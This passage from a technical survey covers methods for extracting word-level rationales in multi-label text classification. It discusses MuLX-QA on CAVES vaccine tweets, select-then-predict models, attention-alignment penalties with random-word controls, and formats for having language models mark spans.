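When MuLX-QA was trained without negative questions, which ask about labels a tweet doesn't have, its pair precision fell from 0.418 to 0.060 because it never learned to reject a label. Its recall rose from 0.491 to 0.588. These figures are consistent with a model that returns words for all 12 labels on every tweet. CAVES tweets have 1.23 labels on average, so such a model with a recall of 0.588 would have a precision of about 0.588 × 1.23 / 12 = 0.060.

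This failed version returned an answer for every label, so its recall measures how often it found an acceptable rationale, regardless of how well it chose labels. That recall is about 59%, not far from the 54% for the multi-task model's correct labels. Even with perfect labels, about two fifths of the rationales would fall below the cutoff.

Increasing the number of negative questions (N) raised precision and lowered recall. On the validation set, pair F1 rose until N reached 5 and then barely changed. With N = 2, the test score was only 0.391, slightly worse than the multi-task model's, probably because training on too few negative questions led the model to predict too many labels. About 90% of the questions for a new tweet concern labels it doesn't have, but in training that share is 62% with N = 2 and 80% with N = 5. Even with N = 5, MuLX-QA predicted about 18% more pairs than the reference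 contains, so its recall is higher than its precision.

Dropping the rule that always includes the extra question about None lowered pair F1 only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.439. The wording of the questions also hardly mattered, and most alternatives, including one as short as "Why" plus the label, still beat the best competing model.

### What one start and one end leave out

MuLX-QA can return overlapping rationales because each label has its own question, but it cannot return a rationale with a gap. The table compares some possible answers with the second annotator's rationale for Country, "Russian ... vaccine" (words 5 and 9).

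| Answer | Words | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5 | 1/2 |
| vaccine | 9 | 1/2 |
| Trump vaccine | 8–9 | 1/3 |
| Russian nor a Trump vaccine | 5–9 | 2/5 |

No unbroken span has an IoU above 0.5, so MuLX-QA could never get this label right under the *ERASER* rule. The CAVES rule accepts exactly 0.5, so MuLX-QA can get the label right by marking either word alone, even though "vaccine" does not refer to a country.

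Suppose a rationale has two pieces of *a* and *b* words, with *a* ≥ *b*, separated by *g* unmarked words. The best single span is either the longer piece, with an IoU of *a*/(*a* + *b*), or the whole stretch, with an IoU of (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *g*). The first IoU is never below 1/2, so a single-span model can pass the CAVES rule on every rationale with two pieces, and the scores barely reflect the error from ignoring the gap. A single span can fail under either rule when the rationale is three single words spread across a tweet, because its best IoU may be only 1/3.

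Training also requires one correct start and one correct end for each question, but Poddar and colleagues don't explain how they turned rationales with gaps into single spans. Using the whole stretch would teach the model to include "nor a Trump" in its rationale for Country, while keeping only the first piece would teach it to stop at "Russian". The references used for scoring seem to have kept their gaps, since one printed example from HateXplain has a reference of two words far apart. MuLX-QA returned only the first of these words, which counts as a match.

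The paper also leaves unclear whether the model can return a single word. The printed algorithm requires the start position to be strictly smaller than the end position, which would rule out "Russian" (5, 5). It would also rule out "unknown" (10, 10), so the model could never reject a label. The precision figures show that it does reject labels, so the strict condition is probably a misprint. A reimplementation should allow the two positions to be equal.

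Gaps could also cost the model a correct label. The softmax makes all positions compete for the same total probability. Suppose the model is torn between "Russian" and "vaccine" as the answer for Country, and gives these invented probabilities:

| | Russian | vaccine | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| End | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

In each row, the words have a combined probability of 0.58, but "unknown" has the highest single value, so the model doesn't predict Country. A multi-task model wouldn't have this problem, because it predicts the label separately. Since MuLX-QA predicts too many pairs overall, missing labels in this way can't be its main source of error on CAVES.

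*ANCHOR* (2026) extracts details of events, such as who was involved, from documents. It uses a sigmoid for each position instead of a softmax over all positions, so several positions can have a high probability at once. It keeps a list of candidate spans and scores each one by the square root of the product of its start and end probabilities.

For Country, this would allow both "Russian" and "vaccine" as answers. However, if both words are likely starts and likely ends, "Russian nor a Trump vaccine" scores just as high, because the formula ignores the words in between. *ANCHOR* leaves the final decision to a larger language model. A model for rationales would need another rule, such as preferring shorter spans, or a mask.

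### How well MuLX-QA did

Poddar and colleagues compared MuLX-QA with their earlier models and with two others that generate their output piece by piece. Paraphrase uses the language model T5 to output each label, followed by "because" and the words that justify it. Unified-BART outputs the start and end positions of those words, then the label. The table shows each model's pair F1.

| Model | HateXplain | CAVES |
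|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, CT-BERT encoder | 0.179 | 0.396 |
| Unified-BART | 0.522 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrase | 0.532 | 0.417 |
| MuLX-QA, RoBERTa encoder | 0.565 | 0.451 |
| MuLX-QA, CT-BERT encoder | 0.568 | 0.489 |

The last row gives the fairest comparison with the multi-task model, because both use the same encoder. In that row, asking a question for each label raised pair F1 on CAVES by 0.093. The RoBERTa version is the fairer match for the two generative models, which weren't trained specifically on tweets about COVID. Its lead over them is smaller but statistically significant, and it has 125 million parameters, against 220 million for Paraphrase and 406 million for Unified-BART.

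The HateXplain scores need more caution because about 41% of the posts are "normal" and have no marked words, and the paper doesn't specify how it scores a correct label without a rationale. If the label alone counts as a match, those posts could account for much of the score. The same uncertainty applies to the None label in CAVES, but few tweets have that label.

MuLX-QA is small but not necessarily fast, because it processes each tweet 12 times, once per label, while the multi-task model processes it once. Poddar and colleagues estimate the running time from N, the number of negative questions, but N applies to training rather than prediction. Twelve passes are manageable for a tweet, but a hospital checking 1,024 billing codes would need 1,024 passes over every record. Poddar and colleagues suggest first running a classifier that needs little compute, then using MuLX-QA only for the labels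 that classifier marks as possible.

They also trained the models on random fractions of the data, from 1% (about 80 CAVES tweets) up. MuLX-QA scored highest at every size on both datasets. On CAVES, Unified-BART was far behind with 5% and 10% of the data, probably because its earlier training didn't prepare it to write positions as numbers. The experiment left out the multi-task model, so it doesn't show whether asking questions takes fewer training examples than predicting masks.

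On about 11,000 Vietnamese texts, the method reached a pair F1 of 0.759, compared with 0.645 for Paraphrase. The texts are either hateful or not, so this is evidence that the method works in another language, but not that it can distinguish between several labels.

### Where the predictions went wrong

Both models had near misses, but Paraphrase chose passages that were much too long, and got the label wrong, more often than MuLX-QA did.

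One CAVES tweet claims that leaked emails discuss keeping quiet about fetal cells. Its reference label is Ingredients, and the rationale is "fetal cells". MuLX-QA predicted the same label with the words "info on the fetal cells". Counting every word would give an IoU of 2/5, which is not a match, but the scoring ignores "the", so the IoU is 2/4, which is. Paraphrase marked the right part of the tweet, about the fetal cells "floating out there", but gave it the wrong label, Side-effect.

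In another tweet, labelled Ineffective, the marked words are "re infect with the same cold". MuLX-QA selected the claim that Pfizer's product "is probably a weak infection agent". The two phrases share no words, so the prediction scores zero, but a reader would probably accept it as a reason for the label. Paraphrase selected "never be a vaccine". Poddar and colleagues call this completely irrelevant, which seems harsh, since the tweet's point is that no vaccine can stop people from catching the same cold again.

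These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that pair F1 understates how useful the rationales are. Poddar and colleagues don't report how a single annotator would score against the merged marks of the others. That score would give a realistic target for a model.

### Newer results on CAVES

Later work predicts the labels much more accurately but does not mark the words that justify them. *How COVID-19 has Impacted the Anti-Vaccine Discourse* (Poddar, Mukherjee et al., 2024) uses the written label descriptions that the annotators received. One of its models, CoV-Ent, takes a tweet and one description at a time and predicts whether the description fits. It is similar to MuLX-QA without the rationale, and reached a label macro-F1 of 0.713. The other, CoV-Gen, is a language model that writes out the descriptions that apply, which a second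 program matches to the 12 official ones. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.853.

*Label-semantics Aware Generative Approach for Domain-Agnostic Multilabel Classification* (Khatuya, Naidu et al., 2025) extended this method by also rewarding the model for text close in meaning to the right description. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.891 and a micro-F1 of 0.925. It is unclear why the descriptions help so much. When the model wrote only the label names, its macro-F1 fell to 0.630, but adding the same descriptions to the input of an ordinary BERT classifier raised its score only from 0.653 to 0.675.

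Better labels would raise the pair scores, but most of the gap to a perfect score comes from errors in choosing the words. A model with labels as good as these and words that matched as often as MuLX-QA's did in the test without negative questions would have a pair F1 of about 0.925 × 0.588 = 0.54, compared with MuLX-QA's 0.489.

*PVminerLLM* (2026) tackles a similar task in health care. It extracts codes, finer sub-codes and the supporting spans from messages written by patients, where the codes can overlap. It scores the three outputs separately and allows for small differences in where a span begins and ends. Separate scores show whether the model does worse on the codes or the spans, which a single pair F1 hides. But according to the published description, a span is wrong only if it fails to align with any reference span. If the scoring program doesn't also compare the codes, a model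 that swapped the spans for two codes would get full marks.

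## Training classifiers to rely on the marked words

Training can also use human rationales to teach a classifier to rely on the words that people marked. The 2007 film-review study did this by adding one constraint to an ordinary classifier. Later methods either give the classifier only selected words or penalise it for attending to the wrong ones.

### Deleting a phrase and comparing

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A high total means positive and a low total means negative. Training normally asks that each positive review score at least 1 and each negative one at most −1, and charges a price for every miss. Zaidan and colleagues deleted one marked phrase from a review and required the classifier to be less sure about the remainder. For a positive review:

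w·x − w·v ≥ μ

Here x is the review, v is the same review without the phrase, w holds the weights and μ is the required drop. For a negative review the sign flips, and training again penalizes violations.

Since the score is a sum, the difference is, up to a scaling factor, the total weight of the deleted words that occur nowhere else in the review. The constraint therefore requires the words in "the romance was enchanting" to contribute at least μ in total towards a positive verdict.

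CAVES would need one such classifier per label. For Country, deleting "Russian" from "I wont take a Russian nor a Trump vaccine" has to lower the score, so "Russian" gets a substantial weight for Country. The second annotator's "Russian ... vaccine" is harder to handle because Zaidan and colleagues deleted one phrase at a time in their experiments. By that rule, "vaccine" alone would have to count towards Country, though the word also appears in tweets about every other concern. They mention the option of deleting both pieces together, which only requires the two weights to add up to μ, so all of that weight can go on "Russian".

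The gain was 3.7 points with 1,600 training reviews, and most of it was available with marks on only half of them.

| Training reviews | No reviews marked | Half marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

This is stronger evidence for marking than the comparison of fully marked with unmarked reviews. If marking doubles the time per review, 800 reviews, half of them marked, take about as long to annotate as 1,200 unmarked ones, and training on them gave slightly better results than training on 1,600 unmarked reviews. But the difference was only 0.7 points on a test set of 200 reviews.

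Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Deleting the marked phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy, but training on the marked phrases alone lowered it even more. The unmarked text evidently holds a lot of useful information, which models lose when they discard it.

### Choosing the words first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed a two-part model. A generator selects some of the words in the text, and the second part predicts the label from only those words. The appeal of this select-then-predict design is that the prediction cannot depend directly on a word the generator left out.

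This method trains a generator to choose words and a classifier to predict the label from them, without human marks. Training rewards the generator for choosing few words that still let the classifier predict correctly. Even a nine-word tweet has 512 possible masks, or choices of which words to keep, so the software can't try them all. It samples a few masks, scores each one and makes the better ones more likely next time.

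Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews, averaging 145 words, whose writers had rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate. Of the words the model chose for appearance, 96% were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that picked words by attention weight. The figures were 95% and 88% for smell, and 80% and 65% for palate. This test is lenient because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, but the model chose only 7% to 14% of the words.

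The design has well-known weaknesses. The two parts can learn to pass on the label through words or symbols unrelated to the text's meaning. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a first part that selects one comma from every text of one class and one full stop from every text of the other, so that the second part predicts perfectly from punctuation. Early mistakes can also persist, because each part learns from the other's untrained output. Label predictions often get worse too, according to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. In its tests, the two-part model's F1 for labels was 0.753 on the invasion biology abstracts (INAS) and 0.930 on film reviews, compared with 0.776 and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier.

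### What a gap costs

Without a limit, the generator could simply select the whole text. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = λ₁ × (number of marked words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between marked and unmarked)

The first term keeps rationales short, and the second favours phrases over scattered words. The table applies both terms to the vaccine tweet. The last column uses λ₁ = 0.06 and λ₂ = 0.12, the values Mendez Guzman and colleagues chose for their best forced-labour model.

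| Rationale | Mask | Words | Switches | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian ... vaccine | 000010001 | 2 | 3 | 2λ₁ + 3λ₂ | 0.48 |
| Trump vaccine | 000000011 | 2 | 1 | 2λ₁ + λ₂ | 0.24 |
| Russian nor a Trump vaccine | 000011111 | 5 | 1 | 5λ₁ + λ₂ | 0.42 |
| Russian | 000010000 | 1 | 2 | λ₁ + 2λ₂ | 0.30 |

The first two masks have the same number of words, but the gap adds two switches and doubles the penalty. Filling the gap would lower the penalty, because the three extra words add 0.18 and the two fewer switches remove 0.24. In general, filling a gap lowers the penalty if the gap is shorter than 2λ₂/λ₁ words, which is four here. So the penalty steers the model away from what the second annotator marked and towards either "Russian" alone or a stretch that includes Trump's name.

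A large enough improvement in the prediction could outweigh this, but that would be hard in the forced-labour model. Its printed formula averages the prediction loss over the 11 labels but sums the penalties. Raising one label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.05, while the gap adds 0.24.

Other versions of the penalty have problems with short texts too. The version in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) pushes the share of selected words towards a preset level, so it also penalizes rationales that are too short. Guerreiro and Martins replace the word penalty with a hard limit, such as 20% of the text, and give a bonus for each pair of adjacent selected words instead of penalizing switches. A 20% limit allows only one word in a nine-word tweet, which rules out both "Trump vaccine" and "Russian ... vaccine".

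Raising λ₂ isn't a reliable way to get longer phrases either. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* reports that the models quickly end up selecting either every word or none.

### A separate selection for each class

The original design picks one set of words per text, so it has the same problem as pooled marks. Chang and colleagues' model, CAR, instead has three networks for each class. For Country, one selector picks words from tweets that have the label, and another picks words from tweets that lack it. The third network, the discriminator, predicts which selector the words came from. Training rewards the first selector when the prediction is right and the second when it is wrong.

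Suppose "vaccine" occurs in 90% of tweets with or without the label Country, while "Russian" occurs in 40% of the Country tweets and 1% of the rest (invented figures). If the first selector chooses "vaccine", the second can do the same and the discriminator learns nothing. If the first chooses "Russian", the second can rarely copy it, since it can select only words in its tweets. The first selector therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common with the label than without it. This also defeats the punctuation code, because commas and full stops are common in both groups of tweets. Chang and colleagues prove that this strategy is best in a simplified case where words occur independently of each other.

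CAR depends on differences in word frequency, so it could select the wrong words when labels often occur together. For example, words about a vaccine's contents are probably more common in Conspiracy tweets than in others, just because many Conspiracy tweets also have the label Ingredients. CAR could then select those words as reasons for Conspiracy.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* uses a different method, self-training, to produce class-wise rationales. A single model reads the full text, predicts the labels and gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each label. During training, the same model also classifies two altered copies of the text for each correct label, one with the low-mask words faded out and the other with the high-mask words faded out. The loss rewards masks for which the model still predicts the correct label from the first copy but not from the second.

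The classifier learns only from full texts. The altered copies change the masks but not how the model classifies, so the masks have to describe a decision the model makes anyway. This avoids the punctuation code and the loss of accuracy.

The masks still tend to select unbroken stretches of words. Each word has a strength wᵢ and a reach σᵢ, and adds wᵢ × exp(−d²/σᵢ) to the score of a word d places away. A sigmoid turns the total into the mask value. Suppose "Russian" and "vaccine" each have strength 3 and reach 4, and every other word has strength −1 and no effect on its neighbours. The three words between them, "nor a Trump", then get mask values of 0.84, 0.77 and 0.84. The two words before "Russian", "take" and "a", get 0.53 and 0.79, so a cutoff of 0.5 would select "take a Russian nor a Trump vaccine".

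The table compares self-training with the two-part model and with a model that learned from human marks. The ranking score measures agreement with human marks, and the comprehensiveness score measures faithfulness.

| Model | INAS: label F1 | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Film reviews: label F1 | Ranking | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 0.753 | 0.272 | 0.367 | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.210 |
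| Self-training | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.697 | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.851 |
| Trained on human marks | 0.730 | 0.557 | 0.396 | 0.980 | 0.670 | 0.638 |

Self-training selects words surprisingly close to those people choose, even though it uses no human choices. The model trained on human choices matches people better on both datasets, but its top words affect its predictions less than the self-trained model's do.

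### Forced labour with and without human marks

Mendez Guzman and colleagues tested whether human rationales help a multi-label select-then-predict model. The model's first part has a separate output layer for each of the 11 indicators of forced labour, so it can choose different words for each. The second part predicts the labels from the chosen words. They trained one version on labels alone and another with an extra loss term that compares the chosen words with the words humans marked, token by token and label by label.

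They built both versions on seven language models and scored them by five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the 2,800 articles in turn. They measured plausibility as the F1 for rationales, counting an IoU above 0.5 as a match.

| Measure | Best model, labels only | Best model, with human marks | Average gain over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.037 |
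| Plausibility | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| Sufficiency (1 is best) | 0.92 | 0.92 | about 0 |

The abstract gives the best model's gains as 10%, 15% and 4%. The first two are relative to the starting score and the third is in points, so the 15% gain in plausibility is a rise of only 0.03. The gain in label F1 is more impressive because all seven models improved.

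In the appendix, the models also got the full set of labels right for only 6% to 12% of articles, with or without human marks. This result is harder to explain, because a program that never assigned a label would do better. The article counts for the 11 labels add up to 2,155, so at least 645 of the 2,800 articles (23%) have no label, and such a program would get all of those right. Either the counts are incomplete or the models assign far too many labels.

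Plausibility varied enormously by label. These are the results for the best model with human marks, for six of the 11 labels.

| Indicator | Articles | Label F1 | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | 731 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 594 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Physical and sexual violence | 289 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Debt bondage | 107 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Restriction of movement | 46 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
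| Retention of identity documents | 30 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Mendez Guzman and colleagues suggest that scores differ between indicators because of the number of examples and how distinctive the language of each indicator is. The number of examples can't be the main factor, because the most common label has one of the lowest scores and Debt bondage, with 107 articles, has the highest. Distinctive language is a better explanation for Debt bondage, but it doesn't explain why confiscated passports were so hard to find. That label has only 30 articles, about six in each test fold, so its score may be unreliable.

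The strict matching rule may be part of the problem. In the paper's sample article, the human rationale for Retention of identity documents is "His passport was confiscated". A model that picked just "passport" and "confiscated" would have an IoU of exactly 0.5, which doesn't count as a match. The model's rationales were on average 37% shorter than the human ones, short enough to cause many near misses like this.

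The paper also doesn't specify whether the second part receives the words for one label at a time or all the chosen words together. If it receives them together, words chosen for one label can influence the prediction of another, so each label's rationale is weaker evidence of which words the model used to predict it.

### Steering the attention

Another method leaves the classifier as it is and adds a penalty on its attention weights. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* calls this kind of penalty the dominant way of learning from marked words. The loss has two terms:

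total loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, use the average squared difference between the attention weights and the human mask, with a λ of 10. Suppose a classifier is learning the label Country for the vaccine tweet, and its attention is 0.2 on "Russian", 0.3 on "Trump", 0.2 on "vaccine" and 0.05 on each of the other six words. The squared differences from the mask 000010000 add up to 0.785, or 0.087 per word, and multiplying by λ gives an attention term of 0.87. If the classifier gives Country a probability of 0.7, the label term is 0.36, so most of the loss comes from the attention term. Raising the weight on "Russian" to 0.8 would cut that term to about 0.05.

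The SRA method applies the penalty to attention from the start-of-text marker in one of BERT's attention patterns. The classifier uses this marker's final representation. On HateXplain, the share of rationales matching the human ones (IoU-F1) was 0.539 with SRA and 0.130 with plain BERT. Macro-F1 for the labels was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for plain BERT and 0.699 for the best earlier method. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below plain BERT's 0.447.

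Muscato and colleagues got an IoU-F1 of 0.557 with the same method after training it on random words, which makes the jump in IoU-F1 look less impressive. Some of the rise may come from the attention concentrating on a limited number of words, whichever they are.

One of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples shows how little attention may affect the predicted label. The post, which is labeled hate speech, compares refugees to rabid foxes. With SRA, the model's attention moved to the words that people had marked and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as "offensive".

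HateXplain has one class per post, so one attention pattern is enough. In a tweet with two labels, the same pattern can't match "Russian" for one label and "Trump vaccine" for the other. A multi-label version would need separate attention weights for each label, as CAML has.

### Random words as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which words the penalty favours. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same family, on film reviews, short film-review snippets, hate speech and opinions for or against a topic. For some models, the penalty favoured the words in the human rationales, and for others it favoured the same number of random words, avoiding the marked ones where possible.

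The penalty often improved label predictions, most of all with only 100 or 200 training examples, and on most datasets it also helped on texts from other sources. But random words often helped as much as human marks. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty works mainly as noise, which stops a model from memorising its training texts. They checked this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Models trained without the penalty began to memorise after 70 to 100 steps, but those trained with it didn't, whether it used human marks or random words.

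Human marks did better in an experiment with a planted shortcut. The researchers took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that positive reviews had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. A model could then learn the punctuation instead of the sentiment. They tested on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation swapped. A model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all of the swapped reviews wrong. The table gives the label F1, averaged over three runs. Each model used the version of the attention loss that had worked well on ordinary film reviews.

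| Model and penalty | 25% altered: swapped | 25% altered: unmodified | 75% altered: swapped | 75% altered: unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, human marks | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, human marks | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

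When three quarters of the training reviews were altered, human marks raised BERT's score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words barely changed it. The scores on the swapped reviews show that the marks weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. The advantage of human marks depended on the version of the loss. With another version and the same share of altered reviews, BERT scored 0.78 on unmodified reviews with human marks and 0.43 with random words. With some versions, human marks and random words did about equally well, and in a few cases random words did better.

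### When marks improve the labels

The survey's table lists 18 studies that trained models on marked words. All report some improvement and none reports a decline, though two found a change of less than 1% on one of their measures. Studies that find no benefit are probably harder to publish, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost none of the 18 show whether training on random words would have worked as well.

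*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* is more informative because it repeats the same test 56 times, adding an attention penalty to four models on 14 versions of six tasks. The penalty raised the average F1 in 27 of these tests, about what one would expect if it had no effect.

However, ten of the 27 improvements held up consistently across repeated runs: five of six for BERT, three of seven for Pythia, two of eight for ModernBERT and none of six for GPT-Neo. The largest gain that the paper discusses is for BERT on recognising arguments, where F1 rose by 14% when the test covered topics absent from training and by 1% when the topics were the same.

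The penalty may have done better with tuning, since the paper adds the two losses without weighting them. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best weight λ varies greatly with the dataset, its size and the formula for the attention loss.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* also found that sufficiency, the degree to which the marked words alone are enough to predict the label, did not predict which rationales would help. Where the penalty did help, the improvement was mostly on texts where the model also needed the unmarked words. How several annotators' marks were merged seemed to matter more than sufficiency. On HateXplain, the union of the marks mostly helped more than the intersection, which gives some support to the choice that Poddar and colleagues made for CAVES.

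Training on rationales barely changed label accuracy on CAVES, which fits this pattern. The training set has about 7,000 tweets, and the encoder had already learned from millions of tweets about COVID. The test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, so relying on shortcuts would not lower a model's test score. The tweets are also short, so the model has little text to search. The forced-labour articles are long and several of their labels are rare, so marked words could help more there.

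Results on film reviews are similar. In 2007, marks raised the accuracy of a classifier with no pretraining by 3.7 points. By 2025, an ordinary pretrained classifier reached an F1 of 0.965, and one trained on human marks reached 0.980, a difference of about three reviews on a test set of 200.

A fairer test for CAVES would train models on 100 or 200 tweets, once with the marks, once with random words marked instead, and once with no marks. It would then score the models on tweets about other vaccines, such as the flu and measles tweets from the 2023 competition.

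### More faithful or only more plausible

Training on human marks reliably makes a model's rationales look more like human ones, but the model may not use the marked words to make its predictions. The attention loss changes one set of weights among many, and the prediction can depend on all the others.

Eilertsen and colleagues raised IoU-F1 fourfold without improving comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency score improved from 0.057 to −0.013 (lower is better), so the highlighted words alone supported the prediction better. On Portuguese comments, however, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.57 to 0.95 for LIME and SHAP, which explain an ordinary model after training by altering its input. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions*, the model trained on human marks likewise matched people better than the self-trained model did but had lower comprehensiveness. These scores come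 from different classifiers, so small differences are unreliable, but the gaps on INAS and the film reviews are large.

Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP to test whether the penalty changed what the models relied on. The penalty moved attention towards the marked words but didn't change SHAP's explanations. They cite a 2025 study by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz that found the same with other explanation methods. But the shortcut experiment shows that human marks did change what the models relied on, because a model can't do better on reviews with unreliable punctuation unless it relies less on punctuation. SHAP didn't detect this change, so its unchanged explanations on the ordinary datasets don't prove that the models relied on the same words as before.

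The forced-labour model's comprehensiveness improved slightly, by 0.017 on average. Its design makes a stronger case for faithfulness, because its second part receives only selected words, whether or not people marked them.

The 2007 constraint targets faithfulness more directly than the attention loss does. It requires the classifier's score to fall when the marked phrase is missing, which is the same drop that comprehensiveness measures. Zaidan and colleagues built this requirement into training twelve years before *ERASER* made comprehensiveness a standard test.

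Per-label marks, unlike pooled marks, would allow a further constraint that none of these studies tried. Deleting a word marked only for Political should lower the probability of Political and leave the probability of Country unchanged. The second annotator marked "vaccine" for both labels but "Trump" only for Political, so the constraint would apply to "Trump". A model that had learned to treat Trump's name as a sign of Country would violate it, even if the model's highlighted words matched the annotators' perfectly.

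## Using language models to mark the spans

The classifiers in the last two sections learned from thousands of labelled texts, and several also needed words marked by people. A large language model can mark words without this training, by following written instructions like the ones the CAVES annotators received.

A language model can mark words that support a label someone else has chosen, or it can choose the label itself and then mark words to justify it. The first case is annotation, and the main concern is whether the marked words are good support for the label. In the second case, it also matters whether those words led the model to the label.

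### One request or several

*LLMs as Span Annotators* gave models the human annotators' guidelines and asked for a list in which each item contained a reason, the quoted words and a category, in that order. In a trial on 84 computer-written reports, removing the detailed guidelines cut the F1 of Llama 3.3 from 0.20 to 0.11 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.25 to 0.20. Leaving out the reasons made little difference, and five worked examples helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1.

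When a text can have several labels, the software can send one prompt per label or one for all of them. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used one prompt per label on the forced-labour articles. They gave the model the definition of one indicator, asked whether the article contained evidence of it, and then asked for the words that showed it. Spans for different labels can overlap because each answer is about a single label, but this method would take 12 prompts per tweet on CAVES.

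A single prompt for all the labels is cheaper and lets the model compare similar ones, such as Conspiracy and Ingredients. However, the model may mark spans less accurately when it has to do more at once. Kmainasi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, one prompt that asked only for propaganda spans and another that asked for five kinds of output together. With the combined prompt, F1 for the spans fell from 0.093 to 0.035 in Arabic and from 0.108 to 0.072 in English. That prompt combined five tasks rather than five labels, though, and stronger models may do better.

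A compromise for CAVES would be to ask for all the labels in one prompt, then ask for the words that justify them in a separate prompt for each label. With an average of 1.23 labels per tweet, this takes about 2.2 prompts per tweet.

### Quotes, numbers or tags

A generative model outputs text, so it has to identify a marked word, such as word 5, in writing. The table shows three ways it could report the second annotator's marks on the vaccine tweet.

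| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Quoted text | Political: "Trump vaccine". Country: "Russian", "vaccine" |
| Word numbers | Political: 8–9. Country: 5, 9 |
| Tags in a copy of the text | `I wont take a <Country>Russian</Country> nor a <Political>Trump <Country>vaccine</Country></Political>` |

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares these formats on four tasks, using open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.3, on two tasks. One is finding names, and the other is an artificial search for word patterns that may occur several times in a text, where only some of the occurrences count. The score is an F1 based on shared characters, where 100 is perfect.

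| Format | Names | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Character positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Quoted text | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Quoted text and occurrence number | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Language models count characters badly because they process text as tokens, so asking for span positions works only if the software numbers the words first. Tags were the most consistent format across the four tasks, but the model has to copy out the whole text to insert them. That hardly matters for a tweet, but for an MDACE inpatient chart of 19,372 tokens, the model would have to write out all of them to mark a few dozen.

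Quotes are short, and an occurrence number shows which "deaths" in the Gibraltar tweet a quote refers to. Gemma 4, the strongest of the four models, scored 94.7 on the repeated patterns with numbered quotes and 93.3 with tags.

### Finding the words again

The software then has to turn the answer back into positions. For quoted text, the program that Kmainasi and colleagues wrote works in three steps:

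1. It repairs the list if the model left out a comma or stopped in the middle.
2. It looks for the stated occurrence of each quote, first exactly, then allowing for variant Arabic spellings, then ignoring capitals.
3. It drops duplicates and any quote that it can't find.

For tags, it counts the characters the model has copied so far and checks whether the tagged words appear at that position. If they don't, it takes the nearest unused occurrence.

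The third step can remove a rationale without anyone noticing, because models tend to correct what they copy. For example, a model may return "wont take" as "won't take", which isn't in the tweet. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, asked open models for exact quotes that supported a claim, and counted an answer as invalid if it contained words that weren't in the source. The worst model, Mixtral, gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the texts.

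LogitMatch, a method from Semin and colleagues, prevents a model from misquoting the input by restricting what it can write. When the model opens a quote, it can start only with a token from the input. After that, it can only continue with the text that follows or close the quote. This raised Mistral Small's score on finding grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0. In that task, a model might correct the mistakes it is supposed to quote. Llama's score on finding names fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.8.

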